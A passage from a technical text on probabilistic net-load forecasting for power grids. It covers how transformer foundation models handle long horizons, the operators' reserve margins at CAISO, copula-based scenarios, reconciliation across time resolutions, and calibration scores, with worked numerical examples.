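Moirai 2.0 keeps one branch per quantile. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, set out the steps:

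1. The model forecasts the first block and returns nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for each hour.
2. The software makes nine copies of the history. It extends the first with the 10% quantiles, the second with the 20% quantiles, and so on.
3. The model forecasts the next block from each copy. Nine copies with nine quantiles each give 81 values for every hour.
4. The software sorts the 81 values and takes their 10%, 20% and further quantiles up to 90%. These nine numbers are the forecast for that hour, and they also extend the nine histories for the next round.

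Without the last step, the number of histories would grow from nine to 81 and then to 729.

The first version of Toto used sampled trajectories, as Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) explain in *This Time is Different*. At each step, the software draws a random value from the predicted distribution, appends it to the history and continues from there. It repeats this many times and calculates quantiles from the resulting paths, as with Sundial.

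The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table lists the number of passes each takes to forecast 256 steps in blocks of 64, with nine quantiles or 100 trajectories. The first block always takes one pass because it has only one history.

| Method | Passes |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1 |
| Median only | 4 |
| One branch per quantile | 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 |
| 100 trajectories | 1 + 3 × 100 = 301 |

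Software can run the branches or trajectories in parallel, so the waiting time grows more slowly than the number of passes. It can also store and reuse the keys and values attention has already computed for the history. In a test by Liu and colleagues with a history of about 10,000 steps, reusing them made a 1,000-step forecast up to four times faster.

### A worked example

Suppose net load changes every hour by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 100 MW. The total change after *n* hours then has a standard deviation of 100·√n MW. Suppose also that a model has learned this process perfectly, forecasts in blocks of 24 hours, and uses only the medians from each block as input to the next.

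| Hour | True standard deviation | Stated standard deviation | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 490 MW | 490 MW | 90% |
| 25 | 500 MW | 100 MW | 26% |
| 36 | 600 MW | 346 MW | 66% |
| 48 | 693 MW | 490 MW | 76% |
| 49 | 700 MW | 100 MW | 19% |

The forecast is correct up to hour 24. In the second pass, the history ends with the median for hour 24, which the model processes as if it were a measurement, so the forecast for hour 25 allows for only one hour of change. Its 95% quantile lies 164 MW above the median instead of the correct 822 MW. An operator who planned to that quantile would run short 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

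Real net load tends to return to its daily pattern, which makes the error smaller. If 90% of any deviation from the pattern carries over to the next hour, and the random changes are the same as before, the true standard deviation levels off at 229 MW. Coverage with median feedback is then 53% at hour 25 and recovers to 90% by hour 48. The operator would still have far too little reserve for the first hours of the second block.

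Branching does much better in the original example. At hour 25, its 90% quantile is about 540 MW above the median, compared with a true value of 641 MW, and its 80% interval covers 72% of outcomes. The remaining error arises because none of the nine histories starts below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile, so each round cuts off the tails. Shorter blocks increase the error because they require more rounds. With one-hour blocks, the 90% quantile would stop rising after three hours, at about 155 MW above the median, although it should reach 628 MW by hour 24.

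Trajectories give the right spread at hour 25 because their values at hour 24 already have the full standard deviation of 490 MW. However, the model predicts each hour of a block separately, so the software also draws each hour's value separately. In a sampled path, the change from hour 23 to hour 24 therefore has a standard deviation of 686 MW, compared with 100 MW for real changes. This does no harm in the example, where only the last value matters, but a real transformer reads the whole history, and such a jagged path may distort its next forecast. Adler and colleagues expect this bias to be larger for longer blocks.

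### Tests of long forecasts

Adler and colleagues tested how feedback affects calibration. They forecast 256 steps with Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0 and Moirai 2.0, varied the block length from 16 to 128 steps, and compared branching with 100 trajectories. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the whole span without feedback, served as references. They used the datasets from their test of output heads, except heart rate and patents, which had too little data.

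All the autoregressive forecasts were overconfident, with intervals that were too narrow. Shorter blocks made this worse, especially with branching. When branching used blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes inside the intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low, averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. Trajectories were generally better calibrated than branching at the same block length. Because longer blocks helped both methods, the bias from jagged paths seems to matter less than the errors that build up over repeated rounds.

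TiRex and YingLong tended to be better calibrated than the autoregressive models and needed far less computing. They also differ from those models in other ways, so some of their advantage may not come from direct forecasting. Adler and colleagues report no results for median feedback, the default in two of the models they tested and the method that does worst in the worked example. Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much worse it makes forecasts. Adding branching to an otherwise identical version of Moirai 2.0 reduced its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades a whole predictive distribution against the outcome, from 0.553 to 0.533, an improvement of about 4%.

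Within a single pass, coverage does not necessarily fall as lead time increases. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a test on simulated series, the 80% intervals of TimesFM-3 covered 78.6% of outcomes one step ahead and 81.4% over all 12 steps. These figures are averages across scenarios, and coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* found that calibration differed more between lead times when the horizon was longer, so a single coverage figure for the whole horizon can hide poor coverage at some lead times.

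None of these experiments compares feedback methods on electricity data. The nearest evidence comes from *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), which measured coverage for each day of forecasts up to 30 days ahead. Coverage stayed between 73% and 84% for the foundation models and an ensemble. For DeepAR with weather inputs, it fell from 78% on the first day to 52% on the thirtieth, because the intervals did not widen as the uncertainty grew. DeepAR is not a transformer, but it does feed sampled values back, so sampling alone doesn't guarantee that intervals widen enough. The intervals of a naive forecast that treats demand as a random walk widened too much, and its CRPS rose from about the same as that of a simple seasonal forecast to 42% above it.

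Toto 2.0 replaced trajectories with a single pass, but for very long horizons it has a second mode that forecasts in blocks and feeds each block's medians back as input. Khwaja and colleagues used this mode to forecast synthetic waves up to 8,192 steps ahead. The larger versions' forecasts correlated well with the signal, but this measure doesn't depend on the width of the intervals. Khwaja and colleagues acknowledge that classical statistical models still have an advantage here, because their intervals grow correctly with the horizon if the model fits the series.

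### Short and long patterns in one model

Net load varies within minutes as clouds pass, over the day with solar output, and over the week with working hours. A 24-hour patch summarizes a day with little computation but can blur a steep evening ramp. Shorter patches preserve the ramp but give attention many more pairs of patches to compare. Multi-scale models are designed to avoid this trade-off in three main ways.

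Some models use patches of several lengths. The first Moirai had a separate set of input weights for each patch length, so it could cut five-minute data into long patches and daily data into short ones. Liu and colleagues went back to a single length for Moirai 2.0 and report that this made the model faster and more accurate. Their ablation study adds the design changes step by step but doesn't test this one separately, so the size of its effect is unknown.

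Other models have a coarse branch and a fine branch. With two weeks of hourly history, the coarse branch could take 14 daily averages and the fine branch the last 48 hourly values, so the model would process 62 values instead of 336. The coarse branch supplies the general level and the weekly cycle, and the fine branch adds the current ramp. The model merges the two branches before the output head.

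A third design assigns different lead times to different experts, which are small networks inside the model. A network that shares all its weights between lead times may learn to forecast the distant hours better but the next hour worse, because the distant hours contribute more to the training loss. In the worked example, the lowest achievable pinball loss is proportional to the standard deviation, so hour 24 contributes 4.9 times as much as hour 1. Za'ter and Hodge describe Tiny Time Mixer as a model with such experts. It had larger errors than the other foundation models in nearly all their tests, but it has only about a million parameters and is not a transformer, so these results are weak evidence about the value of the experts.

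The ablation by Liu and colleagues provides better evidence for longer blocks than for multiple scales. Predicting several patches per pass reduced CRPS from 0.560 to 0.527, a larger improvement than from branching. Even so, Moirai 2.0 ranked fourth among foundation models on short horizons, sixth on medium ones and eighth on long ones.

A much simpler alternative to all these designs is a linear model, which forecasts each future hour as a weighted sum of past values. With 336 past hours and 24 future ones, it has 8,064 weights, and it can reproduce last Tuesday's evening peak in this Tuesday's forecast by putting a large weight on the value from 168 hours earlier. This ability to repeat weekly patterns helps explain why linear models beat many transformers on strongly seasonal series in the comparisons that Za'ter and Hodge cite. A linear model's weights are fixed, however, so attention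 can help when the best weights change from day to day. Za'ter and Hodge did not include a linear model in their own tests, so their results don't show how much attention improves forecasts for the Texas grid.

### Which inputs matter at each lead time

The most useful input for forecasting the next hour is usually the latest measurement. If 90% of a deviation from the daily pattern carries over from one hour to the next, the current deviation explains 81% of the variance one hour ahead, 28% six hours ahead and less than 1% a day ahead. Weather forecasts matter more for tomorrow, but they lose most of their skill after one to two weeks. Beyond that, the only useful inputs are the calendar and the climate, which is the range of weather normal for the season.

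The Texas results fit this pattern. Without weather inputs, TimesFM's average demand error was 1.01% of the peak one hour ahead, 1.23% six hours ahead and 2.82% 24 hours ahead. Adding weather inputs reduced the day-ahead demand errors of five other models, all transformers, by 4 to 7%. Za'ter and Hodge tested weather inputs only for the day ahead, so their results don't show whether the benefit is smaller at shorter lead times. They report larger gains for wind and solar, but those figures need caution because the day-ahead errors for wind and solar differ by 0.13 to 0.17 percentage points in all ten models, which is suspiciously regular for such different sources.

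The training data should contain the weather forecasts that were available at the time, with the same lead time as those used in operation. A model trained on measured temperatures instead learns how demand responds to a temperature that is known exactly. In operation it receives tomorrow's predicted temperature, which may be two degrees off, and its intervals will be too narrow because they leave out that error.

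### Choosing a horizon, a resolution and an update frequency

The horizon should reach the last hour that the decision affects. For plants committed at noon for the following calendar day, that is usually hour 36. If a plant that starts at 8 p.m. that day must run for at least six hours, the horizon should extend to hour 38, since the operator will be paying for that plant until 2 a.m.

The resolution should be as fine as the steps in which the operator can act, and usually no finer. Hourly averages can conceal a short peak, and Khwaja and colleagues warn that coarser data extend the horizon but lose spikes and other fast changes. Finer data require more steps to cover the same period, which can be more than a model can forecast in a single pass. Totals and ramps over several hours are a separate difficulty because they depend on how the errors in different hours are linked.

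| Decision | Horizon | Resolution | Steps | Sensible update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 12 | every 5 minutes |
| Unit commitment, hourly market | 36 hours | 1 hour | 36 | after each new weather forecast |
| Unit commitment, 15-minute market | 36 hours | 15 minutes | 144 | after each new weather forecast |
| Maintenance | 6 weeks | 1 day | 42 | daily or weekly |

The hourly schedule fits into one pass of any model discussed here. The 15-minute schedule fits into one pass of Chronos-2 or Toto 2.0 but not of TimesFM 2.0, which outputs at most 128 steps. If the operator issues that forecast at noon, the first block ends at 8 p.m. the next day. With median feedback, the stated uncertainty would suddenly shrink at that point, close to the evening peak. To avoid this, the operator could switch to a direct model or use trajectories. An engineer who trains a model from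 scratch could also mix resolutions. Using five-minute steps for the first two hours and hourly steps up to hour 36 takes 58 steps, compared with 432 for five-minute steps throughout.

Updating a forecast is worthwhile if new information has arrived and the operator can still act on it. Meters report every few minutes, but major weather centres typically issue new global forecasts only every six or twelve hours. Rerunning the model every five minutes therefore improves the forecast for the next few hours but hardly changes the one for tomorrow evening. In the Texas tests, TimesFM's demand error six hours ahead was less than half its day-ahead error, which for a zone with a peak of 10,000 MW would mean an average error of 123 MW instead of 282 MW. Six hours ahead, though, only batteries and plants that start quickly can still respond.

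## Combining hours, places and time resolutions

Most of the forecasts described so far give each hour and place its own distribution, called a marginal distribution. But many decisions depend on several hours or places at once. A battery has to last the whole evening, gas plants have to keep up with the rise in net load from one hour to the next, and neighbouring regions can share reserve if they are unlikely to run short together. These decisions need the joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes and can't be worked out from the marginal distributions alone.

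### Totals and ramps

Suppose the forecast error in each hour is normal with a standard deviation of 100 MW, and every pair of hours has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the error in a four-hour total is then 4 × 100² + 12ρ × 100², and the variance of the error in the change from one hour to the next is 2 × 100² × (1 − ρ). A higher ρ therefore increases the variance for the total and reduces it for the hourly change.

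| 95% quantile of the error | Independent | Correlation 0.9 | Moving together exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour total | 329 MWh | 633 MWh | 658 MWh |
| Hour-to-hour change | 233 MW | 74 MW | 0 MW |

Adding the four hourly 95% quantiles gives 658 MWh, which is the correct 95% quantile for the four-hour total only if the forecast errors are perfectly correlated. An operator who assumes the errors are independent would keep 329 MWh in a battery to cover them. If the errors are in fact perfectly correlated, the battery will run out on one evening in five instead of one in twenty.

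For ramps, assuming independence leads the operator to keep too much capacity ready. At a correlation of 0.9, the operator needs plants that can add 74 MW more than the forecast change, but would keep 233 MW ready if it assumed independence. No single assumption about correlation is cautious for both decisions.

The arithmetic for totals also applies across regions. Suppose four regions have normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 100 MW. They need 658 MW of reserve in total if each covers its own 95% quantile. If they share reserve to cover the 95% quantile of their combined error, they need 329 MW when their errors are independent and 520 MW when the correlation between each pair is 0.5. Both shared figures assume that the power lines between the regions can carry the reserve.

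### California's added margins

Suppose the errors in demand, wind and solar are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 600, 800 and 500 MW. The separate margins at the 97.5% level are 1,176, 1,568 and 980 MW, or 3,724 MW in total. The correct margin for net load is 2,191 MW. An operator who holds 3,724 MW runs short in about 0.04% of hours instead of the intended 2.5%, and pays for 70% more reserve.

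CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, added up margins in this way in the summer of 2022. After the day-ahead market closes, CAISO compares the capacity it has secured with its demand forecast and commits more plants if necessary. Operators can raise the forecast in this step to allow for uncertainty. Motley (2023), in *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty*, lists what went into the increase:

- a margin for demand, based on the highest demand on past days with similar weather
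- a margin for wind and solar, based on past forecast errors in similar weather and the low end of the providers' probability forecasts
- an allowance for the movement of solar output within the hour around sunrise and sunset
- further additions by operators, for example for the risk of fires.

CAISO describes the demand margin as a rough estimate. Motley concludes that the sum of the margins was too high during the heatwave from 31 August to 9 September, based on a chart that compares the requirement with the uncertainty CAISO later observed. The chart's marked values range from 4,500 MW to more than 9,000 MW. Four months later, *Advances in the use of wind and solar forecasting* (Motley, 2023) concluded from the same chart that the requirement was too high at the peak and gave poor coverage off-peak. Adding the margins was therefore not reliably cautious, and the off-peak shortfalls suggest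 that some of the separate margins were too small.

CAISO's *Q3 2022 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2022), written by its market monitoring department, shows that the actual adjustments averaged 1,387 MW per hour over the quarter. The largest, 10,000 MW for the hour ending at 6 p.m. on 9 September, was about a fifth of the record demand of 52,061 MW three days earlier. That figure includes more than a margin for uncertainty, because the high adjustments also kept the market from approving exports that no physical supply supported. Bautista Alderete (2022), in *September Heatwave Analysis*, reports that the adjustments raised prices and reduced exports, and that CAISO got through the heatwave without ordering rotating outages.

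The alternative is to estimate the uncertainty of net load directly, which CAISO had been working on since before the heatwave. A quantile of past net load errors reflects any links between errors in demand, wind and solar, but ignores tomorrow's conditions. *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty* (Motley, 2020) presents the mosaic method, which starts from this historical quantile and adds the amount by which tomorrow's forecasts shift the separate quantiles for demand, wind and solar from their own historical values. If the historical net load margin is 2,000 MW and the components' combined margin rises from 3,000 to 3,600 MW, the new net load margin is 2,600 MW.

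In a simulation of California's real-time reserves, this regression approach reduced the average requirement from 603 to 547 MW, while coverage fell from 96.7% to 96.1%. Day-ahead trials over about 500 days gave similar results on ordinary days, but Motley reports a large difference in coverage between the two methods on the most extreme days. *Adapting probabilistic forecasts based on conditions* (Matsunobu, 2024) reports that CAISO replaced the separate wind and solar margins with a combined one in the winter of 2022 and moved to a margin for net load as a whole on 1 July 2023. None of these methods uses a transformer.

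### Building scenarios from marginal distributions

To estimate how long a battery will last, an operator needs scenarios that cover all the hours and places together, not just a single margin for net load. Software can build these scenarios from a transformer's separate quantiles and a record of past forecasts.

The most common method is a Gaussian copula. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes the links between variables, separate from the marginals. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, guarantees that any joint distribution can be split in this way. Zhang and colleagues build their scenarios for MISO as follows:

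1. For each past forecast, find the level at which the outcome fell in its marginal distribution. If net load at six o'clock equalled the predicted 84% quantile, the level is 0.84.
2. Convert each level into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. A level of 0.84 becomes 0.99.
3. Calculate the correlation of these values for every pair of hours and places, and store the results in a matrix.
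4. Draw a random set of normal values with those correlations, for example 1.0 for six o'clock and 0.8 for seven.
5. Convert the draws back into levels, here 84% and 79%, and read off those quantiles from tomorrow's marginal distributions. This gives one scenario.

Repeating the last two steps gives as many scenarios as the operator wants. The marginals still determine how widely the scenarios spread. If tomorrow's forecast for six o'clock has a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 1,200 MW, a draw of 1.0 becomes 31,200 MW. On a settled day with the same mean and a standard deviation of 400 MW, the same draw becomes 30,400 MW.

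The correlations, however, are averages over the past and don't change with the weather. A front that could arrive early or late links the errors in different hours in ways that a calm day doesn't, but the same correlation matrix is used for both. In a Gaussian copula, the link between two errors also weakens as they become more extreme. At a correlation of 0.5, if one error is among its worst 5%, the other is too in 24% of cases. For the worst 0.1%, that falls to about 5%. Errors may not follow this pattern when a storm shuts down many wind farms together, and the scenarios would then understate the risk.

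A second family of methods takes the links from past outcomes instead of a formula. Suppose tomorrow's forecast gives three equally likely values for each hour: 29,000, 30,000 and 31,000 MW at six o'clock, and 28,500, 29,500 and 30,500 MW at seven. The software picks three past evenings and, for each hour, arranges the forecast values in the same order as the outcomes on those evenings.

| | Evening A | Evening B | Evening C |
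|---|---|---|---|
| Past outcome, 6 p.m. | 27,400 (middle) | 28,900 (highest) | 26,800 (lowest) |
| Past outcome, 7 p.m. | 28,500 (highest) | 28,300 (middle) | 26,100 (lowest) |
| Scenario, 6 p.m. | 30,000 | 31,000 | 29,000 |
| Scenario, 7 p.m. | 30,500 | 29,500 | 28,500 |

Meteorologists call this the Schaake shuffle. It leaves the marginals unchanged because it only rearranges their values. However, past outcomes differ partly for predictable reasons. If the sample mixes cold and mild evenings, demand will be high in both hours on the cold evenings, and the scenarios will link the hours too strongly. Ordering the values by past forecast errors instead of past outcomes avoids this.

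Ensemble copula coupling takes the order from a weather ensemble instead. A weather centre runs its model perhaps 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, and software converts each run into forecasts of wind, solar and demand. The links come from the forecast of tomorrow's weather, including the uncertain front. The method usually produces no more scenarios than there are runs, and its links are only as realistic as the weather model's.

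Models that sample whole trajectories, such as Sundial, need none of these steps. The user sums the four hours within each trajectory and reads the quantile from the sorted totals. But if the model samples each site separately, the trajectories don't capture the dependence between sites.

### Two scores for joint forecasts

Scores for marginal distributions can't detect wrong links between hours, so joint forecasts need scores of their own. The energy score extends the CRPS to several values at once. Let *y* be the actual path, and let *X* and *X′* be two scenarios drawn independently from the forecast. The score is

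ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½·E‖X − X′‖,

where the bars stand for the ordinary distance between two paths, the square root of the summed squared differences. The first term is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome. The second gives credit for the distance between scenarios, so that a forecaster can't improve the score by making them all alike. Lower is better, and for a single hour the formula reduces to the CRPS.

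The variogram score compares differences between hours or places. For each pair *i* and *j*, it is

(|y_i − y_j|^½ − E|X_i − X_j|^½)²,

summed over all pairs. The square root limits the influence of very large differences. The table shows the long-run average of both scores for two hours with errors of 100 MW and a true correlation of 0.9.

| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score, one pair |
|---|---|---|
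| Correct | 83 | 5.5 |
| Hours treated as independent | 86 | 23.8 |
| Correct links, but 100 MW too high in both hours | about 120 | 5.5 |

The forecast with independent hours overstates the 95% quantile of the ramp error by a factor of three, yet its energy score is only about 4% worse than that of the correct forecast. Its variogram score is more than four times as high. Forecasters still need both scores, because the variogram score doesn't change if every hour is too high by the same amount. It also doesn't depend on the direction of a change, so a predicted fall of 1,000 MW gets the same score as a predicted rise of 1,000 MW.

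### Adding a copula to a Temporal Fusion Transformer

Zhang and colleagues used both scores to measure how much the copula helps. They forecast 48 hours ahead for six demand zones and the wind and solar farms. They compared the Temporal Fusion Transformer, DeepAR and two linear models, all of which received weather forecasts. The Temporal Fusion Transformer used the histories of many sites together, but it still output separate quantiles. The team retrained the models each month and tested them on one week in each of the first nine months of 2019. For each forecast, they generated 200 scenarios with the copula and 200 without.

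The table shows how adding the copula changed the transformer's scores. Zhang and colleagues use the energy distance, which by their formula is twice the energy score.

| Change in score | Demand | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy distance, all sites and hours | −0.2% | +0.1% | −0.2% |
| Energy distance, total over all sites | −2.1% | −4.8% | −6.9% |
| Variogram score between hours | −0.4% | −3.2% | −1.4% |
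| Variogram score between places | −2.2% | −2.9% | −2.3% |

The first row hardly changes because, with a fixed number of scenarios and very many dimensions, the energy distance measures little beyond the means and the overall variance, which the copula does not change. When the sites are added up, the links between them affect the spread of the total, and the score improves. In a demand example, the copula left the range of scenarios for one zone the same, but made the hour-to-hour changes more realistic and widened the range for the whole system.

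The improvements were larger for the linear models, up to 20% in the energy distance of the solar total. Even so, the transformer without a copula had a better energy distance for the total than any other model with one, for demand, wind and solar. Better marginal distributions therefore mattered more than the copula in this test. On the links between places, DeepAR scored better than the transformer for demand, and the linear models scored better for solar.

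The size of the problem may explain the modest gains. With 376 solar farms and 48 hours, each scenario has 18,048 values, and the correlation matrix has about 163 million distinct correlations. Even at the end, the training data contained fewer than 15,000 hourly starting times, and neighbouring 48-hour windows share 47 hours. A year has only about 180 windows that don't overlap, so many of the estimated correlations must be largely noise. The study also treats demand, wind and solar separately, so its scenarios don't connect demand errors to wind errors, a relationship that California's added margins misrepresented.

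### Making different time resolutions agree

An operator may have a 15-minute forecast for dispatch, an hourly one for unit commitment and a daily one for fuel purchases. Separate models, or even separate runs of one model, usually give totals that don't match. Forecasts are coherent if the energy in the finer intervals adds up to the energy in the coarser ones.

A temporal hierarchy combines forecasts made at several time resolutions. Adding up the finest forecast is simpler but discards useful information, since a daily model may predict the general level better while the 15-minute model predicts the shape. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues introduced the method in *Forecasting with temporal hierarchies* (2017), which *Improving the forecast accuracy of wind power by leveraging multiple hierarchical structure* (2023) draws on for wind farms. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*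 (2023) applies it to electricity demand, making separate forecasts at one-, two- and four-hour resolutions and then adjusting them to agree, a step called reconciliation.

Suppose one model predicts 30,000 MWh for the first hour and 29,000 MWh for the second, while another predicts 59,600 MWh for the two hours together. The hourly forecasts add up to 600 MWh less than the two-hour forecast. If the errors of the three forecasts are unbiased and independent, the best adjustment divides this gap among them in proportion to their error variances, so the least reliable forecast changes most.

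| | Original forecast | Standard deviation of error | Adjustment | Reconciled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 30,000 MWh | 300 MWh | +100 MWh | 30,100 MWh |
| Second hour | 29,000 MWh | 520 MWh | +300 MWh | 29,300 MWh |
| Both hours | 59,600 MWh | 424 MWh | −200 MWh | 59,400 MWh |

The general formula is

ỹ = S(SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹ŷ,

where ŷ lists the original forecasts, ỹ the reconciled ones, *S* is a matrix of zeros and ones that adds up the finest intervals, and *W* contains the variances and covariances of the errors. Independence is rarely realistic, since both models in the example would miss the same heatwave, so the off-diagonal entries of *W* matter.

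Reconciling whole distributions requires every scenario to add up, not just the mean. One approach draws a value from each of the three distributions, divides the gap between them as before, and repeats this many times. The result depends on how the software pairs the draws. The two-hour total has a standard deviation of 346 MWh if the draws are independent and 556 MWh if high draws are paired with high draws. Independent draws also give the two hours a correlation of −0.45 after reconciliation, whereas real forecast errors usually persist from one hour to the next. The narrower distribution would leave the operator with too little reserve, even though it looks better.

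*Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (Jeon, Panagiotelis and Petropoulos, 2018) compared several ways of reconciling distributions, including a new one based on cross-validation. On data from two wind farms in Crete, reconciliation made both point and probability forecasts more accurate. Neither this test nor the one on electricity demand involves a transformer. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* notes that the method requires the mean and variance of each original forecast. A quantile head gives neither directly, so most recent transformers would need an extra step. After a correct reconciliation, the means and the individual scenarios add up, but the quantiles should not.

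Coherent totals also don't determine how net load moves within an hour. CAISO measures the uncertainty of its day-ahead forecast as the highest net load in the real-time market minus the day-ahead value. Motley points out that this difference includes movement within the hour as well as forecast error. If net load rises by 250 MW every five minutes, the last five-minute value is 1,375 MW above the hourly average, and the operator needs that capacity even if the hourly forecast is perfect.

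## Measuring calibration

Testing calibration requires many past forecasts that the model issued before anyone knew the outcomes, from a period not used in its training. A single evening isn't enough, because net load should exceed even a correct 90% quantile one time in ten.

### Coverage, reliability diagrams and histograms

The engineer first checks coverage by calculating, for each quantile level, the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile. The table shows long-run coverage for an hour in which net load has a standard deviation of 800 MW around its expected value. The narrow forecast has a standard deviation of 600 MW, and the wide one has a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. The biased forecast has the correct standard deviation but is centered 400 MW too low.

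| Share of outcomes | Calibrated | Too narrow | Too wide | Biased low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 10% quantile | 10% | 17% | 5% | 4% |
| At or below the 50% quantile | 50% | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| At or below the 90% quantile | 90% | 83% | 95% | 78% |
| Inside the 80% interval | 80% | 66% | 89% | 75% |

The last row alone would be misleading, because the biased forecast's interval coverage is only five percentage points off target even though net load exceeds the forecast median 69% of the time. *t0* (2026), a report on a transformer foundation model of the same name, gives coverage for each quantile level as well as for intervals, because an interval can reach its stated coverage while both ends are too high or both are too low.

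A reliability diagram plots these numbers, with the stated level on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecast follows the diagonal. The narrow forecast lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels, the wide one does the reverse, and the one that is biased low stays below it throughout. Some diagrams show the coverage of central intervals instead of single quantiles. *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models* (2018) gives the rule for these diagrams, which is that overconfident forecasts lie below the diagonal and forecasts that are too wide lie above it. Applying this rule to a diagram of quantiles gives the wrong reading of its lower half.

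The third tool is a histogram of the levels at which the outcomes fell, the same levels that software uses to fit a copula. Statisticians call such a level the probability integral transform, or PIT. A model with nine quantiles from 10% to 90% sorts the outcomes into ten bins, and each bin should contain a tenth of them. For sampled paths, the engineer uses the rank of the outcome among the sampled values. With 1,000 forecasts, the four examples give these average counts:

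| | Lowest bin | Each of the two middle bins | Highest bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 100 | 100 | 100 | flat |
| Too narrow | 168 | 75 | 168 | U |
| Too wide | 55 | 124 | 55 | hump |
| Biased low | 37 | 83 and 94 | 217 | slope |

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes the same shapes. *From Samples to Scenarios* (2025) shows that forecasts from its own model, TimePrism, are slightly too wide, with a slight hump in the histogram and a reliability curve just above the diagonal. The paper defends this as a cautious choice that covers rare, costly events. A grid operator that made the same choice would have to pay for extra reserve every day.

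Solar output needs special care because it is exactly zero at night. A perfect forecast then puts every quantile at zero, so even the 10% quantile has a coverage of 100%. The engineer can leave out the night hours or use the general definition of the PIT used in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021). Under this definition, when an outcome matches many levels at once, the PIT is one of those levels drawn at random, which makes the histogram of a perfect forecast flat again.

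### Sharpness

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Take the settled and unsettled days from the cost example, with standard deviations of 400 and 1,200 MW. A forecaster who can't tell them apart can still issue a 90% interval that covers 90% of outcomes, by making it 3,076 MW wide every day, with half on either side of the centre. A forecaster who can tell them apart gets the same coverage with an average width of 2,632 MW, so the second forecast is sharper. An engineer can measure sharpness from the forecasts alone, without any outcomes, so a sharp forecast may simply be overconfident. The usual aim is therefore to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

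Interval widths in megawatts are hard to compare between a city and a single wind farm, so Adler and colleagues divide each width by the corresponding range of the actual outcomes. For an 80% interval, that range is the distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles of the observed data. A value near one means that the forecast interval is about as wide as the historical spread and adds little information to it.

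### Scores that combine both

A score turns each forecast and its outcome into one number. The CRPS is the energy score for a single hour. With outcome *y*, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|,

where *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast. It also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. For a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so its unit is MW. If the forecast is normal with a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 800 MW, the CRPS is 187 MW when net load is exactly 30,000 MW and 1,162 MW when it is 31,600 MW.

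The interval score, also called the Winkler score, extends pinball loss from a single quantile to a prediction interval. It is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, where α is the probability that the interval leaves out. For a 90% interval, the factor 2/α is 20. A 90% interval from 28,684 to 31,316 MW therefore scores 2,632 if net load stays inside and 6,632 if it reaches 31,516 MW. The interval score also equals the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α.

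All three scores are proper, so the expected score is best when the forecaster states the true distribution or quantile. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) note in *Probabilistic Forecasting* that proper scores assess calibration and sharpness together. They are therefore good for ranking models but poor for diagnosing calibration, since greater accuracy can make up for false probabilities. For example, a model that has errors of 720 MW but forecasts errors of only 480 MW can score better than a calibrated model with errors of 800 MW.

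| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual standard deviation of errors | 800 MW | 720 MW |
| Stated standard deviation | 800 MW | 480 MW |
| CRPS | 451 MW | 420 MW |
| Coverage of the 95% quantile | 95% | 86% |
| Pinball loss at the 95% level | 82.5 | 89.2 |
| Operator's expected cost, with *h* = $5 and *v* = $100 | $8,251 | $8,919 |

Model B has a 7% better CRPS, yet an operator who plans to its 95% quantile runs short almost three times as often as intended and pays 8% more. The pinball loss at the level the operator uses ranks the models correctly, because it is equivalent to the operator's cost. But it doesn't show why B is worse. Gneiting and Resin split the average score into three terms to answer such questions:

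average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. Discrimination is how much the model would improve on that score if its values were correctly calibrated. Miscalibration is the part of the model's score that a perfect correction would remove. For model B's 95% quantile, miscalibration is 14.9, and removing it would lower the loss to 74.3, well below model A's. An operator who compared only the total losses would discard model B, even though it is the better model.

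Real models can also score well despite being poorly calibrated. On a set of blood glucose series, Adler and colleagues found that ARIMA, a classical statistical model, had the best weighted quantile loss, which approximates the CRPS. But its coverage was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for the foundation model TiRex, and its intervals were about twice as wide as TiRex's.

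Benchmark scores also omit the quantiles that matter most for sizing reserve. GIFT-Eval, a widely used collection of forecasting tasks from seven domains, approximates the CRPS with the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, so two models whose forecasts differ only above the 90% quantile get the same score.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Coverage figures can also mislead when they average over different kinds of forecasts. Suppose a model's 90% quantile has 98% coverage six hours ahead and 82% coverage 30 hours ahead. If there are equally many forecasts at each lead time, the overall coverage is 90%. An operator who plans to this quantile would run short 2% of the time six hours ahead and 18% of the time 30 hours ahead.

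*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a November 2026 study, defines three errors that differ in how much cancellation they allow. All three use the quantile levels from 10% to 90%.

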